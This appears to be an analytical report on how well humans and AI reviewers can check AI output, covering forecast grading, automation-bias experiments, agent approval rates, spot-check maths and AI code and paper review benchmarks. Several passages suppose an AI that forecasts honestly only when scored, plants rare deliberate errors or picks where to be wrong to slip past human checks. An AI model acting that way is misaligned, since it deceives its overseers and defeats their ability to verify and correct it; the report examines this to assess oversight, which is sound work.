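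The AI Futures Project has graded *AI 2027* in more detail. This is its April 2025 scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast each measure moved compared with the scenario. The forecasters had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, to be 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. They had expected OpenAI's annualised revenue to reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. Overall, they put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

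That figure depends on the averaging method. The forecasters grouped their predictions by subject because 7 of the 15 concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the average. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Their reason for grouping is sensible, but a grader should ideally choose the method before seeing the results.

In August, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90%. The new estimate left out the mid-2025 test scores and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, so the rise doesn't by itself show that progress sped up. The forecasters' biggest miss was on public attention to AI, which they had measured with a survey, and they wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. They may be right, but forecasters could say the same about any question they got wrong.

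Three months later they had a worse miss. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

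A 4% forecast for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.92. This is only one outcome, and it is uncertain whether the event happened, because METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. But because Lifland and colleagues had published a number, they could see that their model was probably wrong and start looking for the reason. They now expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers sometime in 2027.

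Forecasters who grade themselves also decide what their own words meant. *AI 2027* described models as "frequently updated", and the AI Futures Project, grading its own forecast, counted this as broadly right. A reader commented that nobody had defined "frequently" and gave the prediction a B or B-minus. Outside graders have less reason to be lenient. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), written by an outside grader, assessed a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It found three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. It also stated in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes the verdicts harder to adjust later.

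The 2025 survey was better designed than any of these, since hundreds of people answered the same questions before the outcomes were known. The median forecasts were close on some technical tests, such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the forecast top score was 40% and the actual one was 40.7%. They were much less accurate on revenue, at $16 billion a year for three leading companies combined, compared with an actual figure of $30.4 billion. The blogger behind Planned Obsolescence, who had answered the same questions, reported overestimating test scores and greatly underestimating revenue.

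### How AI forecasters score

AI systems now make forecasts too, and researchers score these far more systematically than anyone scores the forecasts of most human advisers. Newer benchmarks use events that haven't happened yet, because a model asked about a past event may have read the answer in training or may find it in a search. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting site Metaculus, warns that information about the outcome often leaks into tests that use past events.

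*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a forecasting benchmark with 1,000 regularly updated questions. Some come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In an early update, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. A forecaster who gave every outcome that later occurred a 68% chance would score about the same as GPT-4.5, and one who gave 72% would score about the same as the superforecasters.

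By July 2026 that gap had almost closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several systems, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on later questions.

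Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that these people had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams. It also pointed out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model had been shown. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but other evidence supports its point about copying market prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten the market price they were given. That includes the superforecasters, so the comparison on market questions may partly measure how well each side uses the same price.

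Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison, using current human forecasters and hiding their answers from the AI systems. In spring 2026, it had ten professionals and 173 bots forecast events whose outcomes would be known within about five months. On the 99 questions they shared, the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 1.25 points, down from 20 points a year earlier. The 95% confidence interval ran from a human lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37, so 99 questions were too few to show which team was better.

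The latest result, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), is even closer, with a human lead of 0.26 points that could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, compared with nine in the spring. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that AI couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changes his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), although he now works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

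### Short questions and long-range advice

The scores are good evidence that AI systems can forecast about as well as skilled people over weeks or months. Strategic advice mostly concerns longer periods and less clear-cut events. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on one such system, criticizes the main benchmarks for including questions on chess players' ratings and podcast rankings. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked a commercial AI forecaster about a new project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. A philanthropist would pay for a good answer, but it could be many years before anybody can score it.

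Some skill at short-term forecasting should carry over to long-term forecasting. A forecaster who looks up how often similar things have happened and reads the evidence fairly will do better over any period. Other habits may not carry over. Metaculus instructs its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That helps with a question that closes in April, but a ten-year plan often depends on what will change. Tetlock's 25-year questions can't show whether such habits carry over, because his team deliberately chose topics that rarely change, national borders and nuclear weapons status, for the later analysis.

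The 2025 survey is a small test of whether short-range scores can identify the people with better long-range views. Some participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and others expected it later. The two groups did about equally well on the questions about 2025, although their long-range forecasts can't both be right.

A record of long-range forecasts takes years to build. A company that gets ten independent five-year forecasts a year from an AI adviser would need more than eight years to collect 84, and then up to five more for the last ones to come due. After about 13 years it could tell whether the adviser was as overconfident as Ben, but by then it would have replaced the model many times.

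This is a serious problem for the verifiability reply. An AI system with goals of its own could forecast honestly when it expected someone to score the answer and bias its forecasts when it didn't. People would then be reassured by its excellent record on short-term questions when they took advice they couldn't check. None of the benchmarks described here was designed to detect this, since someone intends to score every question on them.

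Conditional forecasts are even harder to score. Suppose an adviser says that a new factory would have only a 20% chance of making a profit within five years. If the company therefore doesn't build it, nobody will find out whether the forecast was any good. An adviser could be far too pessimistic for decades without getting a bad score, because a pessimistic forecast is tested only when the client goes ahead anyway.

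The forecast by Lifland and colleagues has the same problem. They expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they urge companies and governments to slow it. If people follow that advice, the forecast can't be scored as stated.

People can still get an earlier warning by asking for markers along the way. The AI Futures Project describes its method as writing down a detailed path, waiting, and checking whether events are roughly following it. A company could ask its adviser what should be true in six months if a ten-year forecast is on course. But the adviser could pick markers that would come true anyway, such as growth in a market that everyone expects to grow. The company would do better to have someone who doubts the forecast help choose the markers, and to keep the ones on which the two sides expect different results.

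## How often users check AI answers and approval requests

People sometimes skip checking an AI's answer even when it would take only seconds. Researchers measure how often this happens by making an AI give wrong answers on purpose and counting how many people accept them.

### Wrong answers to short puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Many people answer 10 cents, but the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. People can check an answer like this with simple addition.

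In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and another 238 could consult ChatGPT in a window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and the chatbot was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time.

That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the obvious but wrong answer without help. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 points, is an average over all the puzzles, including those where people never opened the chat. If access made no difference on those puzzles, reading a wrong answer lowered accuracy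 by about 27 points.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average self-rated confidence to 77%, compared with 65% for those working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with using a calculator for one step of a problem while still thinking about the rest. But the experiment recorded people's answers and not their thoughts, so someone who got stuck and reasonably expected ChatGPT to be good at arithmetic would look the same as someone who never tried.

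A later experiment with 450 people tested whether motivation helps. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The other group got no rewards or feedback. Among people who consulted the chatbot, those in the first group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, and those in the second rejected 20.0%. The first group also accepted slightly more of the chatbot's right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

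They still followed most of the wrong answers. The paid group solved 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was available and wrong, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle they had to do without it. We can't tell whether the money or the feedback had more effect, because people got both or neither. Money alone may not be enough. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy.

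In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate. But those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%).

### Doctors given faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

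About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors who got flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who got error-free ones. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if the others were unaffected, scores on those three were about 23 points lower.

The comparison group also received AI advice, so the trial measures the harm of wrong advice compared with right advice. It can't show whether doctors who received wrong advice would have done better with none.

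In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI, and the others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The researchers didn't add errors to the advice because GPT-4 already made enough mistakes.

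| Advice the radiologists saw | GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when it was wrong | Accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% | +5.0 points (could be chance) |
| A ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons | 65% | 63–80% | +2.5 points (could be chance) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | +12.2 points |

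The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong. All these figures come from few cases because GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in only four to seven of the 20, depending on the format. They also include radiologists who would have made the same mistake without GPT-4.

Even so, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis or step-by-step reasoning rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses, compared with the 20% that people rejected in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. Besides their training, the radiologists had a scan to compare with the advice. The ranked list seems to have been the worst format for catching errors, even though the right diagnosis was further down the list in three of the seven cases where the first one was wrong.

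Doctors did worse when they only had to approve a text. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply. Four drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of these faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. Doctors writing their own replies would also have made some mistakes, but the simulation had no such group for comparison.

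### How often people open the sources

People in all of these experiments knew they were being studied. Browsing records come closer to ordinary behaviour. Google puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the results of many searches, with links to its sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025, with their consent. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

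Users usually had sources to click on, since 88% of the summaries cited three or more, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, an earlier report on the same data. The typical summary was 67 words long.

But 1% is probably too low an estimate of how often people check. In another 8% of visits, users clicked on an ordinary search result, and others searched again. Some of them may have been checking the summary. The researchers also counted only the first three cited sources. They had to rerun the searches in April to find out which ones produced a summary, so some users may have seen different links or no summary at all.

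But a click can also mean that somebody wants to read more. On pages without a summary, people clicked on a result in 15% of visits, nearly twice as often as on pages with one. They also ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without. The differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for each person's habits and the wording of the search, though this doesn't prove that the summaries caused them. If the summaries did cause them, many people took the AI's answer as final.

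Many of these searchers had no particular reason to doubt the answer. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) gave 12 students a reason by asking them to study answers from nine AI systems and evaluate their accuracy, without mentioning the references. The click rate was highest for ChatGPT, at about 12%. Students hovered over its references more often, at about 22%, which on some systems brings up a preview. Twelve students are too few for a reliable rate, and they may have already known some of the answers, such as why leaves change colour in the fall.

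Checking rates are harder to estimate from people's own reports. In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, knowledge workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used AI. Those reports describe how hard people think they worked, and someone who put in less effort overall could still have checked the most important number.

Interviews give a better idea of how people decide whether to check. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, including students and professionals. The users said they checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were rushed or the AI had been doing well. One said they didn't look at much of an AI agent's work "unless it is not working". Another said that finding a citation to a nonexistent article had "snapped me out of it".

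### Approving an agent's commands

AI agents run commands and edit files themselves, and many can ask for permission before each step. These requests are a small-scale example of the verifiability reply, since the AI proposes an action and a person decides whether it happens.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of approval requests. That doesn't show how many they read, because most of the commands are probably safe and a user who read every one carefully might approve nearly as many. The same post reports that users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents. Users who reject a plan have formed an opinion of it, though they may not have found an error.

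Anthropic also ran an experiment that comes closer to measuring detection. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

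The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, and it has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruption. But many users had already chosen to stop checking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off, and about half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some commands in advance. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to "approval fatigue".

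Judging an agent's finished code takes longer than refusing a command. In the main experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people each used a coding agent to complete six small programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied checks didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee the code was correct.

Participants corrected the hidden error in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't correct it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Halfway through, they saw how their first three solutions had done. They corrected 28% of hidden errors before this and 51% afterwards. Learning about their mistakes may have made them check more carefully, but practice could also explain the improvement.

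### Automation bias

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later in medicine. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias causes. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, as many did with the puzzles. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not point it out.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the clearest experiments on errors of commission, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,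 the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Part of that gap exists because correct suggestions helped the radiologists. But the very experienced radiologists almost certainly knew how to rate a mammogram, and they still misrated more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong.

One explanation is that people pay less attention to whatever a machine seems to be handling. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey for this finding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions when correcting took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

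If people skip checks partly because they take effort, making checks easier should help, and some evidence suggests it does. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer easier than solving the problem alone. The step-by-step reasoning in the radiology experiment may have worked this way. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces overreliance, but it takes up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

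A person can give the same wrong answer as an AI without automation bias. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 difficult questions, 76 of which the AI had got wrong. People who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. But on those 76 questions, people were no less accurate when they saw the AI's two best answers than when they had no help, which suggests that many of them would have been wrong anyway.

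### The rare-target effect

People can also miss errors because the errors are rare, regardless of how much they trust the machine. This is the rare-target effect: people searching for something are more likely to miss it when it seldom appears. For example, an airport security officer who has checked thousands of bags without finding a knife is more likely to overlook one than if every other bag contained a knife. People get used to answering "nothing there" and tend to stop looking sooner.

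The psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported the effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Their experiments used pictures, so applying the result to someone reading code or a legal brief is an extrapolation. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI in fields where mistakes have severe consequences, cites the study alongside research on automation bias.

Some of the experiments with AI agents are consistent with the effect. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones and usually approved it. In the programming study, participants corrected a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when the task just before it had contained an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 cases when they had done one task with correct code in between.

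Neither result is a clean test, because the 11 cases came from six people and Anthropic's testers may have become tired or bored. A better experiment would randomly assign people to AI systems that make the same kinds of error at different rates, such as one output in two, one in ten and one in a hundred, and compare how many errors people catch.

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and people still followed most of its wrong answers. People who got no feedback had little reason to think that errors were common, so this result may not count against the effect. The error rate people expect seems to matter here, and they learn what to expect only from the errors they notice. Someone who misses most errors will think the AI is more reliable than it is, and may then look even less carefully.

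Overseers may also lose the skill they need. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that oversight itself makes people worse at overseeing, and that automation leaves them least prepared for rare events and for situations that call for deep familiarity with the work.

### How a more reliable AI can weaken checking

Automation bias and the rare-target effect imply that people will catch a smaller share of an AI's errors as the AI improves. Whether that leaves them worse off depends on how well they were checking before. The table applies the earlier formula for residual error to two invented examples, where the chance of catching an error is coverage multiplied by the detection rate.

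| | AI's error rate | Chance that people catch an error | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light checking, old AI | 10% | 40% | 6.25% |
| Light checking, new AI | 1% | 5% | 0.95% |
| Thorough checking, old AI | 10% | 90% | 1.1% |
| Thorough checking, new AI | 2% | 20% | 1.6% |

People who checked lightly are much better off with the new AI, even though they now catch almost nothing. People who checked thoroughly are worse off, although their new AI makes a fifth as many errors. They used to catch nearly all of the old AI's errors, and the new AI's improvement doesn't make up for the checking they stopped doing. This can happen only when the new AI's error rate is higher than the error rate that used to remain after checking, here 2% compared with 1.1%. Most people in the experiments above checked much less thoroughly than that, so for ordinary mistakes, they would usually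 gain from a better AI.

Unlike ordinary mistakes, deliberate errors don't necessarily become rarer as a system becomes more capable. Suppose an AI also plants one harmful error in every 10,000 outputs, and people are as likely to catch it as any other error. When ordinary mistakes are common enough to keep people alert, 60% of the planted errors get past the light checkers. With the new AI, 95% get past them, because ordinary mistakes are rarer and people have less reason to check.

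### When it makes sense to skip the check

It would be silly to check everything. A check is worth making if

e × d × L > c

where e is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check would catch the error, L is the loss it would prevent and c is the cost of checking. Suppose an AI gives the opening hours of a shop and is wrong once in 100 times. A wasted trip costs $10, and looking at the shop's website takes 20 cents' worth of time and catches 90% of errors. The check saves 9 cents on average, so it isn't worth making. If the question were about the dose of a drug and a mistake would cost $10,000, the same check would save $90.

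Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", because it can be best to defer to a system that performs better than you do. Their results support this. In the first experiment, access to a right answer raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, and access to a wrong one lowered it by 14. On those figures, a chatbot would improve people's average score if it were right more than about 36% of the time. The chatbot in the experiment was wrong so often only because the researchers had set it up to give wrong answers.

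People also seem to adjust their checking roughly as the formula recommends. Interviewed users checked important work more carefully, and Claude Code's users reject far more plans than single commands. A 1% click rate on the sources of a search summary may be about right if most searches are for things like football results and actors' ages.

The formula is much less helpful to someone who doesn't know e. People who rarely check have little evidence of how often the AI is wrong. Their confidence is no substitute, since the programmers who missed hidden errors were nearly as confident as those who corrected them. An occasional careful check of a low-stakes answer can therefore be more useful than the formula suggests, because it also helps show how far to trust later answers.

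Users also have to recognise a high-stakes output before they check it. A dangerous command appears in the same kind of box as the 50 harmless ones before it, and a person in the habit of clicking "approve" doesn't stop to estimate L each time. Shaw and Nave warn that users "may not know when or why they have deferred". Skipping checks on low-stakes outputs is reasonable, but the habit can spread to high-stakes outputs without anybody deciding that it should.

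The person who saves c by not checking is often not the person who loses L. A doctor who sends a faulty draft without checking it saves a few minutes, but the patient bears the risk. Clients similarly depend on their lawyers to look up citations. Skipping the check can therefore be sensible for the doctor even when the expected harm to the patient outweighs the time saved.

The calculation assumes that e is a stable rate that people can learn from experience. It fails if the AI chooses where to be wrong, as a dishonest adviser could with forecasts it expected nobody to score. Such an AI could be right about every football result and every routine command, and its record would then justify skipping the checks that mattered. Someone who stops checking because an AI has been right so far is trusting it to keep behaving the same way, and the verifiability reply was supposed to make that trust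 unnecessary.

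## Whether spot checks and AI reviewers can replace full human review

People rarely check everything, even when mistakes are expensive. Factories test a few items from each batch, and tax offices audit a small share of returns. Leaving most AI outputs unchecked by people may therefore not matter much if they carefully examine a random sample, or have other AI systems examine every output.

### Random spot checks

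Suppose a share p of outputs is faulty and a check catches a fault with probability d. One random check then finds a fault with probability pd, and n checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

If 1% of outputs are faulty, 100 perfect checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one fault. If each check catches only 21% of faults, the chance falls to 19%. That rate is realistic, since uninstructed reviewers in the code-review experiments caught two of the planted flaws 21% of the time. A 95% chance of finding a fault takes about 300 perfect checks, or more than 1,400 checks that each catch 21% of faults.

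Sampling is a good way to estimate an error rate. The precision depends mostly on the number of checks, so 300 checks are almost as informative about a million outputs as about ten thousand. But a clean sample is easy to misread, because checks can miss errors. If 100 perfect checks find no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. If the checks catch only 21% of errors, the same result is compatible with an error rate of 14%.

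Spot checks also discourage carelessness. If a supervisor checks a random 5% of an employee's work and the employee was careless on 30 items, the supervisor has a 79% chance of seeing at least one of them. An AI system can't be fired, but spot checks may still make its developer more careful, because the developer can lose customers.

### How financial auditors use samples

Financial auditors have worked out in detail when a sample is enough. *AS 2315*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sampling standard for audits of US public companies, allows sampling because examining every item would usually cost more than removing the remaining uncertainty is worth.

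In the standard's example, an auditor examines every twentieth item in a population of 1,000 and finds overstatements totaling $3,000 among those 50. The auditor multiplies by 20 to project an overstatement of $60,000 for the whole population, then compares this with the tolerable misstatement, the largest error the auditor could accept. A projection close to that limit isn't good enough, because the true error could easily exceed it.

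The standard also separates sampling risk from nonsampling risk. Sampling risk is the chance that the sample differs from the whole, and a larger sample reduces it. Nonsampling risk includes the chance that an auditor examines a faulty document and misses the fault, which could happen even if the auditor examined every item. According to the standard, good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. The experiments with planted flaws suggest that this isn't true of code, though it may be true of invoices.

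Random samples are unlikely to catch a single serious error. If one of 10,000 outputs contains a disastrous fault, 100 random checks have a 1% chance of including it. Auditors therefore examine every item large enough that an error in it could exceed the tolerable misstatement by itself, and sample the rest.

It is harder to tell which AI outputs most need review than which invoices do. An invoice lists its amount, but a one-line code change could expose every customer's password without anything on it showing the risk. A team can still read every change to its login and payment code and sample the rest. This would catch some of the worst errors, but not those in code that nobody thought was dangerous.

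Samples also miss errors outside the collection they are drawn from. An auditor can't discover an unrecorded bill by examining recorded bills, so the standard suggests looking at later payments instead. Someone who samples the statements in an AI's safety report will not find a hazard the report left out. And if a team samples only pull requests while its AI agent also changes server settings directly, even checking every pull request will not reveal mistakes in those settings.

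### AI reviewers in a million pull requests

An AI reviewer can examine every output, which removes the sampling problem. At the company where AI came to write most changes, automated review already covered 84% of pull requests. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects to see what happened when they adopted such reviewers. It divided each project's history into three periods: before generative AI reviewed its code, after language models began to comment on changes, and after AI agents, which can also search the project and run tools, joined in.

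The study measured speed as the number of days from opening a pull request to the final decision, per thousand lines of code. In the 46% of projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, this fell from 8.5 days to 6.0 between the first period and the third. In the 32% that adopted agents rapidly, it fell from 10.4 to 5.9. The remaining 22%, which adopted the earlier language-model reviewers rapidly, started at 5.4 days, and their speed did not change significantly.

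Dividing review time by the size of the change makes reviews of large changes look fast, and agents tended to take part in larger changes in both groups that sped up. But at least some of the improvement seems real, because in those two groups, reviews that an agent started, or that involved several agents, were also less likely to last more than two days, a measure that isn't divided by size.

The findings on quality are harder to interpret because the researchers counted warning signs in the review process instead of bugs. The six signs included a change of more than 500 lines, a missing description, and one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. In the projects that adopted language-model reviewers rapidly, the share of pull requests with a warning sign rose by 8.0 percentage points in the second period, and in the third it was still 4.4 points above the starting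 level. The other two groups showed no significant change.

Most of that increase came from authors repeatedly having the same reviewer. This is a real concern because one reviewer's blind spots then affect the whole project, but an AI that reviews everything would set off this warning even if it caught every bug. The study therefore gives good evidence that decisions got faster in most projects, but it doesn't show whether quality improved or more bugs got through.

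When an agent started the review or several agents took part, the agents usually inspected the change and a person then added one short comment, which suggests that people tend to leave the inspecting to an AI that has looked first. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project then merged the change.

### How many bugs AI reviewers find

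Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measured how often AI reviewers detect known bugs. A "lights-off" factory is one where AI both writes and reviews the code, with little or no human supervision. The researchers collected 1,000 past code changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people had confirmed. Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before the change was final, and the rest were found later. The researchers gave AI agents each change and the project as it had been at the time, without mentioning a bug, and counted how often an agent's top five comments identified the bug.

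The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs at an average cost of $2.97 per change. Opus 4.6, which is about five months older, found 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The second figure is more useful because it shows how much an AI reviewer could add to human review.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would find 82.1%. They add the half that people caught to 64.2% of the other half, which assumes that people would have read just as carefully with the AI's comments in front of them, but they may not have. In a controlled experiment that the researchers cite, AI reviews helped expert developers find more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and didn't save them time.

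The agents' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 further changes from two large repositories at one company. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. To recognise the others, an agent needed to know about the rest of the program or run the code. Across the runs that the researchers analysed, agents opened the file with the bug 95.6% of the time but identified the bug only 56.2% of the time, so most of the bugs they missed were in files they had opened.

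Other benchmarks give lower figures. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), four review tools together solved about 40% of tasks built from problems that human reviewers had raised. A task counted as solved only if a separate coding agent revised the code using the tool's review and the revised code passed a test of the human reviewer's point. In one case, a human had asked for a text field with no length limit. Claude Code noticed the limit too, but failed because it suggested raising the limit rather than removing it. The 40% therefore understates how often the tools noticed the problem.

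*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly older models, and the best found about a third of the known bugs. The models' age probably explains much of the gap between this result and Opus 5's. GPT-5-mini, the only model in both studies, found 33.7% of these bugs and 33.4% of those that human reviewers had missed in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, so the two sets seem about equally hard to find.

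Pereira and colleagues also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google. Their AI judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A team that judged the tool only by reading its comments would probably overrate it.

### AI reviewers of research papers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting something a reader would need. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 for about 30 cents per paper. The worst, a commercial product called Reviewer3, found 30. All the systems together found 93.

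Combining different systems therefore helps a lot, but much less than it would if their mistakes were independent. If the 11 systems in Litvak's results had made independent mistakes, their individual scores imply that they would almost certainly have found all 100 errors between them. Instead, they all missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

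In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) tested whether AI models could identify real errors in four published economics papers. Toda had helped identify or correct all four errors and had co-written one of the papers. The table shows whether each model's first answer identified the error. Toda used Gemini 3.5 Flash for the first three papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the fourth.

| Paper | Gemini | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
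|---|---|---|---|
| Tirole, 1985 | No | No | No, but it noted smaller gaps |
| Kocherlakota, 1992 | No | No, but it noted an unproved step | Yes |
| Miao and Wang, 2018 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stachurski and Toda, 2019 | No | No | Yes |

The first paper, by the Nobel laureate Jean Tirole, is about asset price bubbles. Other works have cited it more than 2,000 times, and its error remained for over 40 years. Refine, a paid service that checks research papers, also reported no serious problems at first. When Toda asked about the faulty step, ChatGPT Pro agreed that it was unjustified, and after several more prompts it constructed a counterexample with a complete proof.

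Toda concludes that no model found a true error without substantial human guidance. That seems too harsh on ChatGPT Pro, which identified the problem in three of the four papers after the first prompt. Toda discounts those successes because corrections or critiques of the three papers were already public, and the model could have learned of them in training. But the models had more help than an ordinary reviewer gets, since Toda's first prompt always pointed to the result in question. All four papers were flawed, so the test doesn't measure how often the models would object to a sound proof.

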